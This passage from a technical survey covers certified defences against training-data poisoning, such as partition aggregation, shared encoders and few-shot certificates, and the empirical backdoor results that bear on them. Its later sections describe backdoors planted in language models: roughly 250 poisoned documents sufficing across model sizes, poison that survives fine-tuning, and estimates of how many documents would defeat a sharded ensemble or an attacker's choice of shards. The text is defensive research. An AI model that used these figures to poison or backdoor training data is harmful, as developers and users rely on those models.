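This example is favourable because most of the remaining models vote for the winner in the run-off. If the 14 models had split evenly, cat would have won the run-off by 27 to 23, and the radius would still be 2. The run-off can also change the prediction, and Rezaei and colleagues found that it sometimes lowered clean accuracy slightly, probably because a model's scores for classes it didn't choose are less reliable.

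### How much accuracy do these methods recover?

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from matching experiments that all use the same type of network. Boosted DPA trains 16 models on each shard with different random seeds and averages their scores before casting one vote. Finite Aggregation also uses d = 16, and its columns are for k = 50 and k = 250.

| Method | Models trained (50 / 250 shards) | 50 shards, size 10 | 50 shards, size 20 | 250 shards, size 10 | 250 shards, size 20 |
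|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 / 250 | 46.44% | 19.36% | 44.31% | 34.01% |
| DPA with run-off | 50 / 250 | 49.09% | 21.30% | 46.14% | 37.90% |
| Finite Aggregation | 800 / 4,000 | 48.85% | 19.90% | 46.52% | 37.56% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 800 / 4,000 | 51.18% | 22.08% | 48.33% | 40.71% |
| Boosted DPA | 800 / 4,000 | 50.94% | 25.97% | 45.45% | 36.41% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off | 800 / 4,000 | 52.71% | 27.47% | 46.88% | 39.50% |

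The run-off gives the largest gain for the compute it uses. It adds two to four points without further training, and it does about as well as Finite Aggregation while using a sixteenth as many models. The gains from the two methods largely add up when they are used together.

Almost none of this comes from better classification. With 50 shards, clean accuracy was 70.15% for DPA and 70.57% for Finite Aggregation. With 250 shards, it was 55.84% and 55.90%. Moving from 50 shards to 250 lowered DPA's clean accuracy by about 14 points, and Finite Aggregation recovered less than a tenth of a point. The average accuracy of a base model also hardly changed, as expected when it trains on the same amount of data.

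A larger radius could help indirectly by letting the defender use fewer shards, but in these results it doesn't help enough. At attack size 20, plain DPA with 250 shards certified 34.01% of the pictures, while the best method in the table with 50 shards certified 27.47%. With 50 shards, the radius can't exceed 25, even with overlap or a run-off. A better certificate also can't raise certified accuracy above clean accuracy, which was only 18% in the ImageNet experiment with 16 shards.

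Boosted DPA may be an exception, since averaging over seeds can make each vote more accurate. Rezaei and colleagues report that with 50 shards and a run-off, going from 16 to 32 models per shard raised certified accuracy at attack size 20 from 27.47% to 47.61%. Their largest claimed improvement over Finite Aggregation, about 27 points, comes from this result. But accuracy barely changed when they went from 16 to 32 models on traffic signs, or from eight to 16 on CIFAR-10 with 250 shards. The 20-point gain needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

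### Fewer shards with sturdier base models

These methods all assume that one planted example controls a base model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* drops that assumption for attackers who can change only labels. Its method, EnsembleCert, calculates how many labels an attacker must flip in each shard to change the vote of the model trained on it to a given class, then finds the combination with the fewest total flips that changes the overall result.

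Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 for cat over dog, and cat wins ties. The attacker has to change three votes from cat to dog, so the plain certificate covers two flipped labels. If changing each vote takes 20 flipped labels, the attacker needs 60, and a certificate that accounts for this covers 59.

On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified predictions against a median of 219 flipped labels with ten shards and 173 with 1,000 shards, counting only correctly classified pictures. With ten shards, the plain certificate can never exceed five flipped labels. Using ten shards would also make the accuracy problem much easier, since each model would have 5,000 pictures instead of the 50 it would have with 1,000 shards.

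However, the base models were mathematical idealisations of infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and no non-linear step, which are far from ordinary deep networks. They worked on features that another network had learned from all the pictures without labels. They also used strong regularisation, which limits the influence of individual labels. With very weak regularisation, more shards improved the certificate. In several comparisons, a single model trained on all the data certified more than an ensemble of such models trained on shards, which suggests that splitting can be unnecessary when the learner is robust. Nobody has shown this for large networks trained from scratch, and the result doesn't cover inserted or altered pictures.

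### Splitting by time, contributor or feature

A defender can also choose shards to match what a likely attacker controls. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) measures an attack by when it happens instead of how many examples it involves. Its method, Temporal Aggregation, takes a vote among models trained on data from different periods. The certificate covers attacks that began within a certain time before the prediction, or lasted no longer than a certain time.

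For example, 24 models could each train on one month of data. An attack that lasts three months then reaches at most three models, however many examples it plants. If each model trains on two consecutive months, the attack reaches at most four, so it can't change a prediction that leads by eight votes if ties go to the original winner. This defense works against an attacker with brief access, such as someone who takes over an account for a few weeks, but not against one who plants examples for years. It also depends on trustworthy dates. If the defender downloads old images again, they must be dated by the new download, because their contents may have changed.

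The defender can also split the data by contributor, hashing each contributor's identity so that all their examples go to the same shard. The DPA proof then counts how many people or organisations an attacker must control, instead of how many examples they must poison. Certified federated learning applies this idea to devices or institutions that train a model together without pooling their data. It trains separate models on different groups of participants and combines the models' predictions by vote.

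Assigning all data from one source to the same shard could help greatly against the expired-domain attack on LAION-400M. Withstanding that attack takes at least 160,000 shards if the defender treats each picture separately. If the replaced pictures came from six domains and the defender hashed domain names, the attack could change only six votes, and 12 shards might be enough. But an attacker who can cheaply create many accounts or domains could still poison many shards, and a few very large contributors would make the shards uneven in size.

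Feature Partition Aggregation, from *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023), divides a dataset's columns among the base models instead of its rows. (The ℓ₀ in the title counts how many features change, regardless of how much.) Every base model trains on every example, but uses only some of its features. An attacker who controls three features can affect at most three models, even by falsifying those features in every training example and in the input at prediction time.

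Splitting data by feature works well when features come from separate sources. A lender might get income from an employer, debts from a credit agency and spending from a bank, and one compromised source would corrupt only its own columns. Unlike DPA's certificate, this method's certificate also covers triggers that would fool a model trained on clean data, as long as they change few enough features. The method offers no comparable protection against inserted examples, because one complete false example reaches every model. Each model trains on every example but may lack the features it needs to interpret them.

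## Can shard models learn from data outside their own shard?

With overlapping shards or run-offs, each base model still trains on about 1/k of the data. A defender can also look for base models that need less data. If a model becomes accurate enough with half as many examples, the defender can use twice as many shards, which doubles the largest possible radius. If the Lethal Dose Conjecture is right, no other kind of improvement can raise DPA's robustness by more than a constant factor.

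A base model needs fewer examples if it starts with some knowledge of the task. Developers can supply some of that knowledge, such as the fact that a mirrored cat is still a cat, and the rest can come from data that all the base models share. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, show when sharing is safe. They divide a dataset into trusted data, which the attacker can't change, and suspect data. Every base model receives all the trusted data and one shard of the suspect data. A suspect item's shard may depend on the item itself and on trusted data, but not on other suspect items. DPA's proof still holds under these conditions, because one poisoned item reaches only one model. However, the certificate doesn't cover changes to the trusted data, which reaches every model.

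### Stronger data augmentation

Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of each example, such as rotated or recoloured pictures. The copies stay in the same shard as the original, so they don't affect the certificate.

Wang and colleagues tested this in 2022 in their paper on the Lethal Dose Conjecture. They used the same small network as Levine and Feizi, and trained base models on between 1/50 and 1/500 of CIFAR-10 or the traffic signs. The baseline models used Levine and Feizi's simple image alterations, while the new ones used AutoAugment, ready-made lists of stronger alterations that a search program had found to work well. Base models with AutoAugment were about as accurate as baseline models trained on twice as much data for CIFAR-10, and three to four times as much for traffic signs.

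Wang and colleagues then raised the number of shards until base-model accuracy fell back to the baseline's level. At similar certified accuracy, DPA now tolerated attacks about twice as large on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as large on traffic signs.

Some of the gain may have come from longer training. The baseline trained for 200 passes in batches of 128 pictures. The new version used batches of 16, with 600 passes on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on traffic signs. For a shard of the same size, that is 24 times as many parameter updates on CIFAR-10 and 40 times as many on traffic signs. The experiment therefore shows that better training methods can make models trained on small shards more accurate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

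The CIFAR-10 list of alterations also came from a search on CIFAR-10, so strictly speaking it gives every base model information from every shard. This probably doesn't explain the result, since a list made for ImageNet worked about as well.

Augmentation also helps a single network trained on all the data. If it helps both the ensemble and the single network as much as doubling their data would, the ensemble becomes more accurate but may stay just as far behind. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the gap between the two, and their CIFAR-10 shards held only 100 to 1,000 images.

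### Shared pictures, separate labels

Base models can save far more labelled data if they share all the pictures. In 2020 Levine and Feizi proposed a second method, semi-supervised DPA or SS-DPA, for attackers who can change labels but not pictures. A company might face such an attacker if it takes its own photographs and pays outside workers to label them. The method has four steps:

1. Sort the pictures by pixel value and deal them out to the shards in turn. This is safe here because the attacker can't insert pictures.
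2. Train one network on all the pictures without their labels, so that it learns to turn a picture into a list of useful features. For CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, Levine and Feizi used SimCLR, which trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture and different features to different pictures. For MNIST they used RotNet, in which the network learns to recognise how far a picture has been rotated.
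3. For each shard, train a small classifier on those features, using only the labels in that shard.
4. Let the classifiers vote, and compute the radius with DPA's formula. It now counts changed labels.

Many other semi-supervised methods mix labelled and unlabelled examples throughout training. With these methods, each base model would have to train on all the pictures, so the total computation would grow with the number of shards. In SS-DPA, the defender does the computationally heavy part of training only once, and all the base models share the result.

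| Dataset | Shards | Labels per class in each shard | Base-model accuracy | Clean accuracy | Median radius, in changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 5 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 2 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 100 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 20 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 5 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 18 | 96.35% | 97.09% | 25 |
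| Traffic signs | 400 | 2 | 83.60% | 95.80% | 176 |

On CIFAR-10, splitting the labels reduces accuracy very little. Going from 50 shards to 1,000 lowers clean accuracy by less than two points for SS-DPA and about 26 points for DPA. With five labelled pictures per class, an SS-DPA base model classifies 76% of the test pictures correctly, and a DPA base model 23%. This supports the explanation that large networks lose accuracy on small shards mainly because they can't learn good features there, since a few labels are enough to identify the classes once the features are available.

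The gain on MNIST was much smaller, perhaps because digits are easy to learn from a few examples. But in a test with only the digits 1 and 7, a specialised version of SS-DPA classified 95.5% of the pictures correctly and certified all of those against 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007. That is close to half of the labels, and if half were changed, no method could tell which digit was which.

SS-DPA's CIFAR-10 result of 392 and DPA's best median radius of nine cover different attacks. DPA's certificate covers nine arbitrary insertions or removals, while SS-DPA's covers 392 changed labels but no inserted pictures, because one new picture could alter the shared features and shift the sorted order, which would affect every base model. The two methods can be compared fairly only on changed labels, where DPA certifies nine and SS-DPA certifies more than 40 times as many.

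Shared features don't explain all of SS-DPA's success. An earlier defence by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which simulates random label changes, also used SimCLR features on CIFAR-10, and its median radius was 175. The exact certificates in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* also use such features, but according to Gosch and colleagues, they extend to image datasets only with some loss of clean accuracy.

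### Sharing a citation graph

Labels are scarcer in many graph datasets, where splitting them lowers accuracy even more. Cora-ML is a graph of 2,810 research papers in seven subject classes, linked by 7,981 citations. A graph neural network predicts a paper's class from features of its text and of the papers linked to it. Gosch and colleagues used 843 of the papers' labels for training. A standard network trained on all 843 classifies 79% of the test papers correctly. With 80 shards, each base model gets about ten labels, and the vote is right only about 40% of the time. With 100 shards, clean accuracy is just over 20%, not far above the 14% expected from guessing.

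Gosch and colleagues let each base model create more labels for itself. Every model sees the whole graph and all the papers' features, along with the labels in its own shard. The training then proceeds as follows:

1. Spread the shard's labels along the citations. Every paper gets a score for each class, and each round recomputes the scores as 90% of a weighted sum of its neighbours' scores plus 10% of its original label, if it has one.
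2. When the scores settle, take the 50 highest-scoring papers in each class and treat those guesses as labels. About ten real labels thus gain up to 350 artificial ones.
3. Train a graph network on all these labels, and add its most confident predictions as further labels.
4. Train the final base model on the enlarged set.

Gosch and colleagues call spreading labels co-training and using a model's own predictions self-training. Co-training works better as the first step because it needs no trained model, and a network trained on ten labels predicts poorly. Adding ten artificial labels per class helped little, while adding 600 or more introduced too many wrong labels.

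With co-training and self-training, clean accuracy generally rose to between 70% and 80%, close to that of a single unprotected network. Most of these results use 80 shards. Gosch and colleagues consider more than 100 impractical on Cora-ML because some shards would contain no labels. With 80 shards, the certificate can cover at most 40 changed labels, or about 5% of the training labels. The certificate remains valid because each shard's artificial labels come only from its own labels and the trusted graph.

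An attacker may also add or remove citations. Gosch and colleagues guard against this by splitting the citations among the shards and sharing the labels. Their main experiments used 800 shards, leaving about ten citations in each. Each base model then adds artificial links between papers it confidently puts in the same class, and a second network trains on the enlarged graph.

This raised clean accuracy on Cora-ML to about 76%. A network that ignores citations scores 74%, and attacks on the citations can't affect it. Most of the ensemble's accuracy must therefore come from the trusted labels and text features, and the extra work adds only about two points. When both labels and citations are suspect, small graphs allow only about ten shards, and the certificates hardly cover even one change.

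None of these certificates covers changes to the papers' text features, which every base model uses and which determine the shards. Co-training and the artificial links rely on papers mostly citing others in the same class, so they would need to be replaced for graphs where links usually join different classes. Creating artificial links also takes a lot of computation on large graphs.

### Pretrained encoders

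A defender can also use an encoder that someone else has trained on a much larger dataset. An encoder is a network that turns an input into a list of features. If the defender leaves the encoder unchanged, they only have to train a small classifier on top of it for each shard, often a single linear layer.

In *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022) measured the benefit with CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the public internet. They used bagging instead of disjoint shards, but they still trained each model on only a small part of the STL10 dataset, which has 5,000 labelled training pictures in ten classes. Average certified size is the average number of added, deleted or modified examples that a correct prediction provably withstands.

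| Base model | Clean accuracy | Average certified size |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on raw pixels | 35.2% | 1.3 |
| Deep network trained from scratch | 55.9% | 2.8 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP features | 97.9% | 68.8 |

The encoder improves both accuracy and certificates, because accurate base models agree more often. Training the whole encoder further on each sample gave about the same accuracy and certificates as training only the last layer, but took orders of magnitude more time and storage. A fixed encoder also avoids most of the extra computation needed to predict with many models, since it runs once per image and only the small classifiers run many times.

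However, Liu and colleagues used another 4,000 labelled pictures to help choose their training settings, and the certificate assumes these pictures are trusted. A defender with 4,000 trusted labels could probably train an accurate classifier without the suspect data. The method is most useful when trusted labels are scarce, but then the defender would have to fix the settings in advance.

A trustworthy encoder doesn't protect the classifier trained on top of it. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) describes attacks on such classifiers. The attacker picks bad parameters for the last layer, works out which features would produce them, and then makes ordinary-looking images with those features. The defender therefore still needs to protect the classifier's training data, by splitting it or in some other way.

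### Certificates for a handful of examples

With a good encoder, ten labelled pictures per class may be enough for the whole task. This is called few-shot classification. Splitting so few pictures wastes information, because a vote records only which class each small classifier predicts, not how close the decision was. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) instead measures how far the new picture's features are from those of each labelled example. For each class, it discards an equal number of the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest, then predicts the class with the smallest average.

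Suppose there are five examples per class, and the defender discards the two largest and two smallest distances, which leaves the middle one.

| Class | Distances to the new picture | Middle distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Dog | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 |

The prediction is cat. If an attacker replaces two cat examples with very distant pictures, the middle cat distance rises to 0.5, which is still below dog's 0.8. Replacing two dog examples with very close pictures lowers the middle dog distance to 0.6, still above cat's 0.3. Replacing one of each gives 0.4 for cat and 0.7 for dog. The prediction stays cat whichever two examples the attacker replaces. But an attacker who replaces three cat examples controls the middle cat distance and can change the prediction.

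Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, add the class names to this calculation. CLIP can also turn text into features, so their method, LeFCert, measures how close a picture is both to the examples and to a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". They compared LeFCert with FCert and DPA, using the same kind of encoder for all three, on tasks with five classes and ten labelled examples per class. The first three datasets contain pictures. Cora and CiteSeer are citation graphs, for which they used a different encoder, GraphCLIP.

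| Dataset | Clean: DPA | Clean: FCert | Clean: LeFCert | 3 altered: DPA | 3 altered: FCert | 3 altered: LeFCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 88% | 88% | 98% | 60% | 72% | 96% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | 88% | 92% | 98% | 66% | 70% | 92% |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 94% | 96% | 96% | 66% | 66% | 84% |
| Cora | 75% | 71% | 79% | 26% | 31% | 45% |
| CiteSeer | 65% | 53% | 65% | 16% | 19% | 49% |

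The last three columns give certified accuracy against three altered examples out of 50. Even plain DPA does better here than on networks trained from scratch. FCert's advantage over DPA is uncertain. Each picture dataset was tested with only 50 pictures, so the 12-point gap on CIFAR-FS amounts to six pictures, and the two methods tie on the bird pictures. The comparison also assumes that an altered example affects only one DPA shard, but it could affect two if shards were assigned by hashing each example's content.

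LeFCert's lead is larger, and most of it comes from the class names, which the attacker can't poison. Without them, LeFCert reduces to FCert. None of the three methods certified any picture against five altered examples, because the attacker could then control half of the examples in a class. Lai and colleagues exceeded that limit only by also assuming that the attacker's changes to each picture are tiny.

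A certificate is still useful for 50 pictures, even though people could inspect that many by hand. An attacker who knows the encoder can give a picture the features of another class with changes too small to see, so a careful reviewer would find nothing wrong with the picture or its label.

### Can the defender trust what the models share?

All these certificates cover only the data that the defender splits or trims. Suppose an attacker has poisoned an encoder so that any picture with a yellow patch gets the features of a cat. The defender trains 250 small classifiers on clean shards, and all of them correctly learn that those features mean "cat". Given a photo of a dog with a yellow patch, all 250 vote for cat, and the certified radius is the largest the formula allows. A large radius is therefore not evidence that the encoder is safe.

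A larger certified radius may mean that the prediction depends more on the shared component. CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples by comparing them with the class names. No change to the task's training data could affect such a classifier, so its certified radius would be unlimited, and all of the poisoning risk would lie in the encoder.

An attacker could realistically poison the data used to pretrain an encoder. CLIP's training pictures came from the public internet, where an attacker can replace some pictures cheaply by buying expired domains. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) describes an attack that poisons an encoder's unlabelled training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can poison encoders, but treat encoder security as outside the scope of their work. The problem also matters for language models, because developers usually start from a pretrained model.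 Ghitu and Wicker extended partition certificates to language models.

The defender can train the shared component on data from a different source than the suspect data. For example, a hospital worried about poisoned scans from outside clinics might have an encoder trained on its own archive. An older dataset may also predate any attacker's interest in the task. This is a reasonable defense against someone targeting one particular classifier, since they would have had to poison the encoder before knowing that anyone would use it for that purpose. It is weaker against an attacker who plants a general backdoor in a popular encoder and waits for people to build on it.

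A backdoor leaves an encoder's ordinary predictions intact, so high accuracy on clean data can't justify trusting the encoder. Better evidence would be a record of who could add to the training data, along with file fingerprints made when the data was collected. The defender also needs to know that the published parameters came from that data, ideally because someone independent has repeated the training and got the same encoder.

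If no encoder has such a record, the defender can divide the shards among several encoders. Suppose 250 shards are split evenly among five encoders, and the winning class leads by 180 votes. One poisoned encoder could switch the votes of all 50 models that use it, cutting the lead by 100. The remaining lead of 80 would withstand 40 planted examples if the winner also wins ties. This works only if the same attack can't reach two encoders, which is hard to establish when their developers collect data from the same websites.

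*PoisonedEncoder* tests a related defence that needs only one source of data. The defence trains a separate encoder on each of several random samples of the pretraining data, then takes a vote among the classifiers built on them. The vote also limits the effect of poisoned pretraining data, but each encoder learns its features from less data, so the original loss of accuracy can return at the pretraining stage.

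## Does splitting stop attacks larger than the guarantee covers?

An ensemble may withstand attacks far larger than its certified radius, because certificates assume that one poisoned example is enough to control a base model, while most known attacks need many more. If an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples to work on a single model, splitting can stop it by leaving too few in each shard. Splitting doesn't help against an attack that needs a certain percentage, because each shard contains about the same percentage of poison as the whole dataset.

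*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single example can plant a backdoor in linear models and in ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, under certain mathematical conditions. The attacker needs to know only general facts about the other training examples, such as how many there are. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models that learn from captioned pictures. Planting three examples among 3 million made the model assign a chosen picture to a chosen class 40% of the time. A backdoor needed about 300 examples to work half of the time, probably because it has to work on pictures the model has never seen.

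### Backdoor tests on ImageNet

Wang and Feizi tried larger attacks on their ImageNet ensembles in 2023. They pasted a black square onto the centre of randomly chosen training pictures and relabelled them as class 0. After training, they put the same square on all 50,000 test pictures and counted how many the ensemble assigned to class 0. The square was 16 by 16 pixels in one version, a sixteenth of the picture's area, and a single pixel in the other.

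The large square had these success rates:

| Shards | 32 poisoned pictures | 64 | 128 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.27% | 85.22% | 95.04% | 98.27% |
| 3 | 54.20% | 82.23% | 90.78% | 97.56% |
| 4 | 56.86% | 78.34% | 92.21% | 96.45% |
| 7 | 47.36% | 75.21% | 89.70% | 97.34% |
| 9 | 50.64% | 64.57% | 88.70% | 97.24% |
| 16 | 22.51% | 56.71% | 83.50% | 97.25% |

Each poisoned picture counts as two changes, so even the smallest of these attacks makes 64 changes. With 16 shards, a certificate against a switch to class 0 can cover at most seven changes, because class 0 wins every tie. Splitting still cut the attack's success rate from 70.27% to 22.51%. But 384 poisoned pictures, or 0.03% of the training set, were enough for a success rate above 96% with any number of shards.

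Splitting worked much better against the one-pixel trigger, which is harder to learn. With 1,281 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 67.36% of the time against a single network and 0.35% against 16 shards. Even a perfect classifier would have an attack success rate of 0.1%, because one test picture in 1,000 belongs to class 0.

Even when the attack failed, the ensemble probably misclassified most of the patched pictures, because with 16 shards it classified only 18% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Its low accuracy may also have helped the attacker. When 16 weak models spread their votes over 1,000 classes, the leading class may have only three or four votes, so the attacker has to control only about that many models. If the base models were accurate and mostly agreed, the attacker would need about half of them.

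### Poisoning overfitting

Wang and Feizi attribute these results to what they call poisoning overfitting, in which an attack works less well on a smaller training set even when the same percentage of it is poisoned. A model trained on only a few poisoned pictures can memorise them without learning to associate the square with class 0, so the square does not affect its prediction on a new picture. Beyond the certified radius, an ensemble resists poison better than a single model only if this effect occurs.

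The effect is easier to see from the average number of poisoned pictures per shard. This table covers the two largest one-pixel attacks, in order of that average.

| Poisoned pictures per shard | Shards | Poisoned percentage | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 0.1% | 0.35% |
| 142 | 9 | 0.1% | 0.96% |
| 183 | 7 | 0.1% | 1.91% |
| 240 | 16 | 0.3% | 2.13% |
| 320 | 4 | 0.1% | 4.48% |
| 427 | 3 | 0.1% | 15.45% |
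| 427 | 9 | 0.3% | 16.93% |
| 549 | 7 | 0.3% | 29.08% |
| 961 | 4 | 0.3% | 66.90% |
| 1,281 | 1 | 0.1% | 67.36% |
| 1,281 | 3 | 0.3% | 75.04% |
| 3,843 | 1 | 0.3% | 80.89% |

The attack's success rate never falls as the number of poisoned pictures per shard rises, whereas at a fixed poisoning rate of 0.1% it ranges from 0.35% to 67.36%. The two ensembles with 427 poisoned pictures per shard were about equally vulnerable, although one had three times as much clean data in each shard. A smaller attack, with 384 poisoned pictures, fits the pattern less well because it succeeded against the single network only 0.52% of the time, less often than the attack with 320 in each of four shards.

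With the large square, the attack needed fewer poisoned pictures per shard when the shards were smaller. Eight poisoned pictures per shard gave a success rate of 56.86% with four shards and 83.50% with 16. Splitting therefore protected the ensemble less than the number of poisoned pictures per shard alone would suggest.

Poisoning overfitting also depends on the attack. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the dataset. Success rates changed, but not consistently in one direction. In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020), an older attack always did more damage on larger datasets and barely worked on one with 100 examples. A redesigned attack still worked on that small dataset. The fine-tuning attack by Draganov and colleagues depended on the percentage of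 poison, so splitting the data at random would probably not weaken it. Wang and Feizi point out that attackers could design attacks to avoid poisoning overfitting.

Some attackers only want to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured this damage in language models trained on partly corrupted text and found that it roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share of the data. Splitting leaves that share unchanged in each shard, so it would probably offer little protection.

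### Do small shards resist backdoors or just learn less?

A model trained on little data learns everything less well, so it may also fail to learn a backdoor. On ImageNet, a base model trained on a sixteenth of the data was right only 11% of the time. Yet the same weak models learned the large square almost perfectly from about 24 examples each, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. But a single pixel is a much subtler pattern. The base models were also narrower than the single network and trained for fewer steps, and either difference could have made them miss the pixel.

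Researchers would have to vary the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently to separate the two explanations. For example, they could put 400 poisoned pictures into training sets of 80,000, 320,000 and 1.28 million, train the same network on each, and test each network on its own, without a vote. If a shortage of clean data weakens backdoors, the attack should do worst on the smallest set. If the number of poisoned pictures matters instead, it should do about equally well on all three. They would need to run the test twice, once with equal numbers of passes over the data and once with equal numbers of training steps, because a network trained on a smaller set gets fewer updates in the first case and sees each poisoned picture more often in the second.

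A second test could train the models on a harmless rule using the same number of examples, such as how to distinguish a rare class from another that differs only in a small detail. If splitting erased this rule as readily as the backdoor, it would be removing rare patterns in general, including useful ones.

Carlini and Terzis did part of the first test in 2021. When they shrank the training set and kept the number of poisoned examples fixed, the attack's success stayed almost constant. Evidence from language models is consistent with this result.

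### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues trained language models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and repeated every run with three random seeds, training 72 models in total. Anthropic, which took part in the study, called it the largest investigation of poisoning to date when it published the results in 2025.

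Souly and colleagues measured how well the gibberish backdoor worked by comparing the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when the words in a text are harder to predict, and an increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training was more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few for the backdoor to work.

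The runs with half and double the data test the effect of dataset size directly, because the model stays the same. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents with half, standard and double the data, so a fourfold difference in clean data had little effect on the number needed.

Smaller experiments gave similar results for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

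The number of poisoned examples needed varies between backdoors. In another fine-tuning experiment, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data.

All these models are small by current standards, and gibberish and language switching are simple behaviours. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier studies found harder to plant.

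### Does the poison survive later training?

Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it, which could remove a backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025), using models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. They poisoned 0.1% of the text, then turned the models into chatbots by fine-tuning them on example conversations and then applying direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

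Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after the later training. One produced gibberish, one made the model repeat its private instructions, and one, which needed no trigger, made it favour a certain product or false claim. The fourth was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. It failed because the models hadn't reliably learned the behaviour, not because the later training removed it.

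The gibberish attack also survived when only 0.001% of the text (one million tokens) was poisoned, but had no clear effect at a tenth of that amount. This is consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues, whose 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. However, Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their results can't show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned tokens mattered.

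Souly and colleagues had more success at removing a backdoor. They fine-tuned two poisoned models to answer German questions in English, the opposite of the planted behaviour. The language switch almost disappeared in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and its success rate fell below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A defender who doesn't know what an attacker has planted would find it harder to choose suitable examples. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, although those researchers planted them during fine-tuning.

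Later training might help an ensemble more than a single model, if backdoors learned from only a few documents are easier to remove. Nobody seems to have tested this. The later training data would also have to be trusted or split, like anything else the base models share.

### What a near-constant number would mean for shards

If the number of poisoned documents determines whether an attack works, even a few shards could protect a language model against attacks far larger than the certificate covers. This is an inference from experiments on single models, and nobody seems to have tested it by pretraining an ensemble of language models.

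Suppose a defender uses 10 shards, and an attacker plants 250 documents but can't choose where they go. Each shard gets about 25 and rarely more than 40, well below the 100 that failed at every model size. The attacker would need about 2,500 documents to get 250 into every shard. If the true threshold is slightly above 100 per shard, a little over 1,000 would be enough.

A certificate with 10 shards covers at most five insertions, and one that covers 250 insertions needs at least 500 shards. Using 10 shards would reduce accuracy much less than using 500. With a scaling exponent of 0.3, 10 shards double the part of the loss that comes from limited data, while 500 shards multiply it by about 6.5.

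Having to supply ten times as many documents may not stop a determined attacker, since language models can write thousands cheaply. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any material into the training data, not producing enough of it. Someone who controls a large website might get 2,500 documents into the data almost as easily as 250.

The estimate also assumes that poisoning a small shard takes as many documents as poisoning a large dataset. The runs with half and double the data support this assumption. The formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results also support it, since they imply that poisoning a dataset 100 times larger takes only about three to five more examples. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results. On ImageNet, however, the large square needed fewer examples in smaller shards, and the same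 could be true of some backdoors in language models.

Training on the same data repeatedly is another risk. In the pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues, the models saw each poisoned document once. A defender who wants to recover accuracy might train on each shard many times, which repeats the poison too. If the number of times a model sees poisoned documents matters more than how many different ones there are, ten passes over 25 poisoned documents could have the same effect as one pass over 250. The certificate would still hold, but any protection beyond it might disappear.

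### Can the attacker choose the shards?

An attacker who can choose where documents land only has to poison enough shards to win the vote. If all 10 base models would otherwise agree, the attacker needs to control six, which would take 1,500 documents instead of the 2,500 needed to poison every shard. A close vote takes even fewer. If the correct answer leads by 6 votes to 4, the attacker needs to control only two of the models that voted for it, which would take 500 documents.

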